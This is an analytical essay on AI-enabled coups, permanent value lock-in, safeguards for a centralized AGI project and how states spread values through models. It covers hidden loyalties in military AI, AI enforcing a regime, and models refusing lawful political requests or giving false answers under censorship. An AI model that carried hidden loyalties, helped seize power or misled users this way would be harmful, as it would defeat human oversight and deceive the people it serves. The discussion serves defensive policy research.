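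The preserved goals would also need enforcement. AI systems that shared them could do the work of the police, the army and the civil service, monitor one another for drift, and consult a stored copy of the original when unsure what it would want. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution like this could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible, but do not predict that it will happen. Finnveden also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent.

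Some people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the case for it. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer, argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of this was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but a technical argument can't settle whether rulers would manage to set up such a society.

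A group that seized power would first have to agree on which goals to preserve. Each member would know that whoever lost that argument would lose it permanently, so each would have a strong reason to betray the others early. In 1953 Stalin's colleagues arrested Lavrenty Beria, the feared head of the secret police, within four months of Stalin's death, and they needed loyal officers to do it. AI reduces the number of supporters a leader needs, but factions could still form until one person controlled all of it, though that might happen quickly.

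Perfect copies would also preserve any mistakes in the original. A dictator's instructions from 2035 would not cover every situation in 2135. The regime might drift after all if the AI could interpret them freely, or respond badly to something new if it could not. A ruler who had trained the AI wrongly might even lose power to it. A permanent regime would have to give its AI exactly the goals it intended, which developers still can't do reliably.

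*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have fallen. AI might prevent resistance and failed succession, but a rival country with equally good AI could still win a war. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a field such as AI might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough for long enough. He has been right so far, since the best open models are about three months behind the leading American ones, but a fast intelligence explosion could prove him wrong.

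### What the published probabilities rest on

Nobody has ever carried out an AI-enabled coup, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the odds, and the few published estimates are personal judgements. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in established democracies and none involved soldiers that could not refuse orders.

| Author | Event | Estimate |
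|---|---|---|
| Davidson | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | about 10% |
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan | The same, if only one country is left | 25% |

Davidson told AXRP that his estimate of the chance of a coup was "very made up". He doubted two of the necessary steps: that a leader would do something so outrageous, and that the technical side would work. He gave each about a 40% chance, which comes to 16% for both, and rounded down to about 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a president and a company executive could each attempt a coup. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. He set no deadline, so the estimate is hard to compare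 with others.

Caplan's figures come from a reading of twentieth-century history and take no account of AGI. The contrast between them is the most useful part. He thinks the danger is 250 times greater in a world with one country than in a world with as many as today. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall risk of 5% would imply about a 20% chance that one state ends up governing everyone. If AGI makes that outcome more likely, the overall risk would be correspondingly higher.

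Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over this kind of scenario, and that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also considers a permanent regime not particularly likely, because it would have to overcome technical problems as well as resistance at home and abroad. It gives no probability, which may be more honest than giving one when there is so little data.

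### Safeguards inside a central project

Forethought proposes safeguards that would make AI less useful to someone planning a coup. Each would help against some threats, but in a central project somebody would usually have the authority to undo it.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Clearly illegal orders | Whoever directs the training |
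| Dividing command of military AI among many officers | One person ordering a coup | A leader who can replace the officers |
| Buying military AI from several developers | A hidden loyalty in every system | A government that merges the developers |
| Independent audits of models and training data | Hidden loyalties | Whoever grants security clearances |
| Giving legislators and auditors access to the strongest AI | A leader's private advantage | Whoever decides what is secret |

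Some of the detailed proposals would cost little to implement. A project could take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights just after training and store it in several places, so that any later tampering could be detected. Robots could have an off switch that works without the AI's cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. If a country had two separate developers, one company's AI could control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down, but the country would lose this safeguard if it had only one central project.

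*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Staff could raise safety complaints anonymously, through a representative, with a body required to resolve them. The project would also plan how to respond to an attempted power grab from within. But reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, internal auditors, risk monitors and selected executive branch officials. If the president attempted the power grab, his own appointees might hear about it first. Forethought recommends also informing legislators from every major party, which better suits this threat.

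#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers and officials can refuse to help someone seize power, and training AI to refuse would restore some of that check if AI replaced them. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude already says the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But a model's refusal is only as reliable as the training behind it, and a government with the weights could train the model to comply or ask for a version that was never trained to refuse.

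The law can also be unclear when it matters most. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the American constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force. In a crisis, a president and a court might each claim that the law supports them, and a president with good AI could prepare very persuasive legal arguments. Davidson suggested that an AI might follow its best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith.

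Filan also worried about AI that obeys the law too strictly. The United States exists because thirteen colonies broke British law, and a perfectly law-abiding army would have stopped them. Davidson agreed that this was a serious problem. Once AI runs the armed forces, its training will determine what it does if, for example, California declares independence, even if nobody has considered the question. He would like AI to use some judgement in such cases, but an AI allowed to depart from the law for good reasons could also do so for bad ones.

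#### Who would enforce the rules

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts, because many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. It also argues that nobody knows today who will be in a position to stage a coup, which gives nearly everyone a reason to support strong rules now. That argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer, because the people likely to be in that position will be able to guess that they are.

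Forethought considers contracts among the hardest safeguards to remove, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since tested this safeguard. The company kept its last two restrictions and won most of its case in court, but the Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies. A central project might have no outside supplier whose terms could restrict the government.

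Davidson still thinks a carefully designed central project could carry less risk of a coup than the situation when he spoke to AXRP, when few rules restrained the companies or the president. He thinks several well-regulated projects would be even safer. For a central project, Forethought recommends oversight by courts, several legislative committees and, ideally, allied countries. Foreign inspectors would be harder for a president to dismiss than his own officials. He could bar them from the building, but their governments would then know that something was wrong and might still have time to respond.

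## How a state's values would reach other countries through AI

A country that relied on another state's AI for schoolwork, medical advice and office work would absorb some of that state's values, even if nobody planned it. Values spread by default when developers train a model on whatever text they can get and foreigners then use it. A state imposes its values when its officials deliberately decide what a model may tell foreigners, or make access depend on accepting their rules. Much of what happens today falls between the two, because governments write rules for AI at home and companies then sell or give away the same models abroad.

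If a state imposes its values through AI, other countries can protest to its government or bargain with it. Responding is harder when the values spread by default, because there may be no decision to reverse.

### Who can rewrite the model

A change to the model constitution, or to the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, can alter a model's answers in every country at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and reversed it, and South Africa's government had no part in either decision.

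OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they train their models to follow, so outsiders can at least read them. In 2025 OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people around the world what they thought of its principles and adopted some of their suggestions, but it made the final decisions. Chinese developers have less freedom to choose their models' principles, because state rules settle many political questions. In a central project, whether American or Chinese, officials would make these decisions.

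### Training data and language

Governments can influence models they don't control by influencing the text those models learn from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies showing that this already happens. In two tests of commercial models, they found that questions in Chinese drew more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. Beijing controls its media mainly to influence its own citizens, but American developers who collect Chinese text from the web also collect some of the propaganda.

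These tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media from memory much more often. Newer models may memorise more of everything, so this doesn't show that their answers have become more favourable to Beijing.

The United States gains more from this channel without trying, because about half the text on the web is in English and much of it is American.

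### Chinese rules on what models say

Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). The internet regulator recorded 238 services that completed the required filing in 2024. It also checks models after release, and in a campaign from April to July 2025 it had companies improve their filters for politically sensitive content.

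The detailed requirements are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the standard mainly targets content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying and criticism of the party's monopoly on power. A companion standard on training data took effect the same day, and a draft translated by CSET listed violations of socialist core values first among the risks. In September 2026 the same standards body updated its broader AI safety framework but kept the basic approach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

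An earlier version of the safety standard, issued in 2024, shows how developers turn such values into training targets. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5% of those on a second list, which included questions about China's political system and history. Developers therefore had to train their models to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether. CSET notes that it is unclear how strictly officials can enforce the newest standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

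The 2023 rules formally cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that restrictions that a company trains into a model's weights go wherever the weights go. Restrictions that run only on the company's own servers don't spread this way.

### American rules on what models say

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order also calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI, so its idea of neutrality starts with a judgement against one side. David Sacks said DEI was the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against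 "woke" AI* (2025).

In December the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies now put the two principles into contracts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that a supplier that breaks the principles can lose its contract. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them.

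| Point of comparison | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What officials require | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values |
| Who must comply | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Main penalty | Loss of the contract | Refusal of permission to launch, fines or closure |
| Effect on foreigners | Indirect, if a company uses one model for everyone | Indirect, if the restrictions are in the weights |
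| Challenge in court | Realistic, with an uncertain result | Possible on paper, but courts rarely restrain the party |

China's rules reach much further at home than the American neutrality order does. An American company can ignore the order if it gives up federal customers, while a Chinese company that ignored the 2023 rules could no longer serve the public in China. American companies also have a better chance in court. A supplier could argue that the government was punishing it for its views, and the government would reply that it may choose what it buys. The August ruling for Anthropic doesn't settle that question, because it concerned retaliation for the company's public criticism.

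Neither country wrote its rules mainly for foreigners. It is unclear whether any American company has changed the model it sells abroad because of the order. But maintaining two versions costs money, so a company may prefer to give everyone the one that satisfies the US government.

### Exported systems, standards and conditions

A second order that Trump signed the same day openly sought to ensure that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration runs the resulting programme, and an official there said it would help build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values".

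Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November the department chose the first 33. Each offers a complete system, from chips and data to models and applications, and American diplomats will present them to foreign governments as a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The sellers get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. One of them, the software company Salesforce, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud service and on models from several developers.

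A foreign tax office that bought such a system would find it harder to replace than a chatbot, and would inherit the seller's decisions about which records to keep and which requests to refuse. But the sellers would probably have exported much of this without the exports programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme to serve foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. If they are right that it has mainly approved such deals, the programme has so far done little more to spread American values than ordinary trade would have.

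China has had a less certain start exporting complete AI systems. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Free model weights, which are distributed without a sales team, have spread much further.

Technical standards carry values less visibly. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards developing countries often adopt as policy. The suggested uses included police checks on people in public places, so a country that adopted the standards might also adopt assumptions about what the police may do. American companies and officials also try to influence standards, and the July export order lists standards among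 the things the United States wants other countries to adopt.

Conditions on access are the clearest form of imposition, but so far Washington has used them mainly to keep China out. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment as it prepared for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The United Arab Emirates has since obtained advanced American chips, though it is still not a democracy. A new rule restricts the sale of chips to outside companies' data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Officials could make a licence conditional on changes to a country's speech laws or school curriculum, but there is little sign that they have done so.

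### Whose values models express now

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. The models answered 36 questions about moral intuitions and 19 from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The 19 questions asked whether acts such as divorce are ever justifiable. Each model took the surveys 20 times under each set of instructions. The human answers came from about 1,000 people for the moral questionnaire and about 5,200 for the World Values Survey.

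All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the study's similarity scale, 1 means the same pattern of answers and 0 means no relation. On the World Values Survey questions, American models scored about 0.32 higher for similarity to Americans than to Chinese people, and Chinese models scored about 0.29 higher. These figures exclude five models that refused some questions. Using the language of the people in the comparison raised similarity by only about 0.04, as did telling the model that it shared their nationality. Like Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

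*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the developer's country matters much more. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model to rate how favourable its description was. Western models were relatively positive about people known for supporting human rights and minorities. Chinese models were especially critical of people known for opposing China's government. The effects of language and country were hard to separate because, for instance, a Russian model learns from more Russian text.

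One possible explanation for both results is that governments and companies pay more attention to politics than to private morality. Beijing, for example, has more reason to check a model's answers about a dissident than its answers about casual sex. A model's political answers may then reflect its developer's country, while its answers about private life reflect the mostly English text that developers everywhere use. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and both used models that are now old.

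The user's language can affect a model's political answers more than the choice of developer does. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The models argued each side of a topic and then wrote about it neutrally, and the researchers measured where the neutral text fell between the two arguments. Language accounted for 62% of the consistent differences, and the choice of model for 12%. The differences between languages matched the values of each language's speakers no better than chance, so a Thai user may get a different answer from an American user, but not one closer to Thai values.

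#### Censorship tests

The effect of state rules is clearest in what models refuse to discuss. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five less than 3%. The gap was much smaller for less sensitive questions, so weaker technology in the Chinese models can't fully explain it. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu could not recognise that answer as censorship.

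Most of those models date from 2023, but Liu and colleagues found similar restrictions in recent ones. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused outright.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional country |
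|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it refused and recommended official channels. Chinese models were also wary of organising in general, refusing 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 24% of requests to express support. When the researchers asked in Chinese, outright refusals depended less on whether the request concerned China, but evasive answers were much more common.

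American models also treated requests about China differently, though less often. They refused no requests set in foreign democracies, including those set in American cities, so the test provides no evidence that they were protecting the American government. Chinese companies aren't alone in this caution. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Russian models refused questions about political figures at very high rates when answering in Russian.

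The middle column matters most for someone outside China. The Chinese models would have been more likely to refuse a Kenyan who wanted help with a local petition, even though the Chinese government had no stake in it.

### Whether AI changes people's minds

A model that expresses foreign values may not change what its users believe, but experiments show that models can change users' views, at least in the short term. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions in a later questionnaire had moved the same way.

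An assistant can have a similar effect even if nobody designed it to persuade. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. An ordinary American model suggested words as they typed, including pizza and Christmas. With its help, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. The experiment measured how they wrote, so it doesn't show that their preferences changed.

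*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest test of deliberate persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

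Some changes in belief last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk to an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' belief fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later. Evidence against a false claim may have a more lasting effect than an argument about tax policy.

These experiments involved a few conversations, often on subjects that participants had thought little about. Nobody has tested the effect of using a foreign model for ten years. It might be much larger, or people might learn to discount the model's answers, as many Soviet citizens discounted *Pravda*. Children might be affected most, because they would hear a model's account of their country's history before they had another to compare it with.

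### What a state monopoly would remove

One way users can resist today is to ask a model to answer from another point of view. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, passages written by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language, varied far more than the consistent differences between languages or models, mostly because of how the request was worded. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of such research, reports that naming a culture in the prompt brought answers closer to local survey results in more than 70% of countries, though some bias remained. But most people don't ask a chatbot to answer as someone from a particular country would, and in Haslett and colleagues' tests naming a nationality helped only slightly.

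People who hold a model's weights can retrain it to express different political views. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) showed that modest amounts of extra training can move a model to chosen positions on the political spectrum. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions the original had avoided, and published the result. A company that uses R1 without such retraining may pass Chinese censorship on to its customers without realising it.

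Local developers can also change a foreign model substantially. Silma's Saudi developers built it on Google's open model Gemma, but it was among the models furthest from the Western ones in Buyl and colleagues' comparison, so its American origin didn't determine its politics. In Singapore, a government-backed project has adapted Alibaba's Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia.

Developers have only partial control over a model's values because alignment training often generalises poorly. A model can behave as intended in the situations it was trained on but differently elsewhere. China's results fit this pattern. Its rules require socialist values, and its companies have produced models that refuse to discuss certain subjects but still judge private life much as Americans do. This would make it harder for a state to export a whole outlook. But it could also leave other countries with a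 model that is reliable in English and unpredictable in Amharic, rather than one that reflects their own values.

A state monopoly on AGI would first remove the choice between rival models. If the state also kept the weights secret, nobody outside could retrain or adapt the model without permission. Foreign users could still reword their questions, though officials could restrict that too. Poor generalisation would also limit the state's influence until researchers solved it, but a central project would have the best chance of doing so and could then apply the solution to every user.

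Older open models would still exist, but they would be more useful in some fields than in others. A school in Lima could go on teaching history with a model from 2026, but a hospital would probably want the best diagnosis available, and the monopolist's views on abortion or on when to stop treatment would come with it. The monopolist might allow local versions, since Peruvians would be more willing to accept a system that suited them. Its officials would still have to approve each version, and a Peruvian company that disliked their decision would have no other supplier.

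## Whether rule by one well-meaning state could be good for everyone

Suppose the officials who decide what every model may do are honest, capable and kind. Their state controls AGI, no rival can challenge it, and they want everyone to live well. War and poverty have ended, and good medical care is free everywhere. The ruling state's AI also runs the courts, the benefit offices and most of the schools, so people in other countries live by that state's views on family, religion and much else.

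The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. His test is useful here because it requires us to consider the person with the strongest complaint, even if most people are content.

### Three people judge the same world

If the ruling state extended its present laws to everyone, the result would depend on which superpower had won.

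| Subject | American views | Chinese views |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Two adults of any sex can marry, and either can leave without giving a reason | A man and a woman can marry, and couples who agree to divorce must wait 30 days |
| Ageing parents | Adult children owe them little by law | Adult children must support them and visit often |
| Religion | Anyone can found a church | Religious groups must register with the state and accept its supervision |
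| Animals | Factory farming is legal, but cruelty to pets is a crime | Factory farming is legal, and no general law bans cruelty to animals |

A liberal in Montevideo would dislike the Chinese rules on marriage and religion. Under the American rules, she would have nearly every freedom she wanted except the power to change the rules. If the ruling state later restricted abortion, as many American states have done since 2022, her vote in Uruguay would make no difference.

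A religious traditionalist in Lahore could worship freely under the American version, but the courts would not apply Islamic inheritance law, under which a son receives twice a daughter's share, or recognise a second wife. Under the Chinese version, officials would supervise his mosque. The wealth and technology might make matters worse for him by continuing to erode traditional ways of life, and free health care would not make up for that if he believed his grandchildren were losing their souls.

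A Confucian communitarian in Seoul thinks people become good through family life and ritual, and that the able and virtuous should govern. She might accept unelected rulers more easily than the liberal would. She would approve of people visiting their parents but might not want a law requiring it, because Confucius warned that people who fear punishment learn to avoid it without gaining a sense of shame. The American version would trouble her too, because American courts rarely let a son refuse to testify against his father, though they often let a wife refuse to testify against her husband. When someone praised a son for testifying that his father had stolen a sheep, Confucius replied that in his village fathers and sons covered for each other. Other Confucians would judge differently, and some defend democracy.

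All three could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether it was good. A Jain, whose religion forbids harming animals, could reject both versions because of the farms alone.

### Power that nobody can check

Even someone who liked all the rules might object to having no control over them. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) describes people whose laws protect them well from one another but who live under a benevolent colonial government or despot. Pettit calls this domination, because the ruler could interfere in their lives at will and treats them well only by choice. His test of freedom is whether people can look others in the eye without a reason for fear or deference. He wants whole peoples to have this freedom too, in their dealings with foreign states, international agencies and multinational companies.

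A Peruvian health minister might think the ruling state's policy on end-of-life care is wrong. Even if the state had never punished a minister for disagreeing, it could switch off her hospitals' diagnostic AI at any time. She might soften her complaint or drop it, and then the rulers wouldn't learn that their policy was failing, which should worry even people who care only about results.

A critic can reply that power does no harm if it is never used. A parent might gladly accept a loss of national standing in return for a cure for a child's cancer, and that would be hard to call unreasonable. Pettit's argument explains how people could be grateful for the cure and still want a say in how they are ruled, but it doesn't establish that freedom from domination outweighs every other good.

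The ruling state could try to answer Pettit by writing its promises into the model's constitution and giving foreigners copies of the weights. Their good treatment would then depend less on the state's goodwill. But if nobody could amend those promises, Peruvians would be living under foreign rules that even the ruling state couldn't correct. Besides protection from that state, they would need some control over the rules.

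Pettit limits a state's claim against foreign domination to states that represent their people, so a dictatorship would have no such claim. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, objects that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, because the people lose the power to remake their own constitution. She argues that gains in individual freedom can't justify that domination.

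Pettit assumes that the world will remain divided into states. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred separate states to a world monarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He compared the peace of despotism to a graveyard of freedom, and wanted a peace that came from a balance between states and their "most vigorous competition".

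AI weakens the first part of Kant's argument. In his day an order from Madrid took months to reach Manila, but an AI official could apply the same rule in both cities within seconds. A modern world monarchy might therefore govern distant places well. It would also be less likely to fall apart if it governed them badly, so the despotism Kant feared could last longer than he expected.

### A people's claim to govern itself

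In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls asks what rules peoples would choose for their relations if their representatives didn't know how large, rich or strong their own people was. With about 200 countries, a representative who agreed to let one rule would have roughly a 1 in 200 chance of representing it. Rawls thinks the representatives would choose equality, independence, non-intervention and a duty to help societies too poor to support decent institutions. He thinks they wouldn't give up independence for ever more wealth, because a people needs only enough to maintain just institutions and also cares about its self-respect.

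Rawls would extend this respect to some undemocratic peoples. He imagines a Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but people of other religions can worship freely and the government consults every group. He argues that liberal states should treat it as an equal. They may intervene against a state for gross human rights violations, but not merely for being illiberal. Rawls also had reason to doubt that democracies always behave well abroad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the Vietnam War led him to study the defects in the American political system that had allowed it.

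In a Don Dunstan Foundation lecture (2018), Martha Nussbaum finds this approach inadequate for global justice. In her wider work, she objects that a state's representative may not speak for the women and minorities the state excludes. If individuals chose the rules instead, without knowing where or as whom they would be born, they might want stronger rights than Kazanistan offers. But they would also know that they were unlikely to be born in the ruling state, so they could want both a guarantee of basic rights and a vote on how the world's institutions applied those rights.

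Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. Her argument does not rely on national culture or a people's right to its land, and it applies even if the colonisers are gentle. She compares colonialism to a forced marriage, which is wrong even if the husband turns out to be kind.

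Ypi requires consent, but a signature is not enough to show it. The English text of New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi gave Queen Victoria "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", while the Māori text gave her only the government of the land and let the chiefs keep their chieftainship. Elsewhere, Europeans bargained with people who had come to depend on the guns and alcohol that Europeans had introduced. A country whose hospitals already ran on a superpower's AI would be in a similar position when the superpower proposed a new world order.

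Her standard can be met. She praises William Penn's negotiations with the Lenape and Susquehannock peoples in colonial Pennsylvania, in which mediators learned each side's customs as well as its language. Later events support Pettit's point about goodwill. In 1737 Penn's sons used a dubious deed to take a huge area of land from the Lenape, who had no way to stop them.

Ypi also thinks peoples can have a duty to cooperate, so a country might be wrong to refuse fair terms, though nobody would have the right to force it to accept them. An association that began unjustly can become acceptable later if the wronged group gains an equal say in its rules. A superpower that had imposed order in an emergency could therefore make that order acceptable, but only by sharing its power.

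Philosophers still disagree about whether kind colonial rule is wrong in itself. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, places Ypi among those who think it is, and Margaret Moore among those who think colonialism is unjust only because of what colonisers do. Weltman has defended the second view. He also rejects a recent proposal that colonialism's basic wrong is treating the colonised as incapable of running their own lives. He argues that Japan colonised Korea mainly for security and status, and that France invaded Algeria without assuming that Algerians were like children.

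His examples suggest that a ruling state could do serious wrong without looking down on anyone. Its officials might admit that a superintelligence governs better than they do, and let it run their own country too. That would remove the insult of treating only foreigners as incompetent, but the AI would still follow values that one country had chosen.

If Moore and Weltman are right, rule by one state could be acceptable in principle. But the French in Indochina and the Portuguese in Angola said they were there to civilise people, so a state's promise to rule benevolently is weak evidence that it will.

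### How a kind ruler could still get it wrong

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give reasons to think that even a benevolent ruler might never find out that its values were mistaken. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Even that world might contain a terrible wrong that nobody in it noticed. For example, people might own conscious digital minds as property, or fill the world with blissful beings who had no knowledge or friendships.

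Their simplest model scores a future between 0 and 1 on several factors and multiplies the scores. A world that scores 0.9 on five factors gets 0.59 overall. If one score falls to 0.1, the total drops to about 0.07. If all five scores are random, the average total is only about 0.03. These low totals depend on multiplying, since averaging the scores would still give the world with one failure 0.74. Multiplying makes sense if mistreating digital minds spoils everything else, but less sense if good friendships keep their value in a society that also does wrong.

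Their percentages also rest on an unusual measure of value. The best future counts as more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the best future and human extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. Few parents would accept that coin toss. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) adds that a world with a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value could still be wildly better than today's. A ruling state could therefore miss most of the possible value and still leave everyone far better off than they are today.

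A ruler who could ask a superintelligence what is right might still govern by mistaken values. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many early readers thought that even a global dictator with such advice would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, and they explain their doubts in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. A ruler could likewise train AI advisers to share the ruler's outlook and not question it.

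Present agreement about values may also be misleading. Almost everyone wants health and money because they are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people may find that their purposes differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

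If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that the ruler wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, the ruler and a traditionalist in Lahore have little reason to reach the same conclusions, however carefully they both think.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. A majority that cared little about digital minds might agree to treat them well if a minority offered something in return. But if one ruler had a monopoly on power, the minority would have nothing to offer. Compromise also carries a risk of extortion. For example, a group could threaten to torture animals to win concessions from people who love them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such threats could destroy most of the future's value, and a single ruler might be better able to prevent them.

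Independent societies can also learn from one another. If ten societies decide separately, and each has a 30% chance of finding the right policy on animals, the chance that at least one finds it is about 97%, and the rest can copy it. This assumes that they make different mistakes and recognise a better answer when they see one. But the world has nearly 200 independent states, and people still slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which is a reason not to rely on this kind of learning. Animals can't campaign for themselves, so a kind world ruler might end factory farming sooner than a world of separate countries would.

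### How much diversity more people would add

If more outlooks improve the chance of getting things right, it matters how many people need a share of power. Forethought argues that most of the benefit comes well before everyone is included. Giving power to 100 million people instead of one ruler increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while extending it to all 8 billion people adds only about one more. That last estimate is slightly too low, since 8 billion is 80 times 100 million, or nearly two orders of magnitude. It would be about right starting from the roughly 760 million people in the nine countries that would found Forethought's coalition.

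By the same count, American democracy alone would cover more than eight of the roughly ten orders of magnitude between one person and all humanity. China has four times as many people, so it would score higher if its government represented them all, but close to zero if a few party leaders made the decisions. The count therefore depends more on whether a government represents its people than on how many countries take part.

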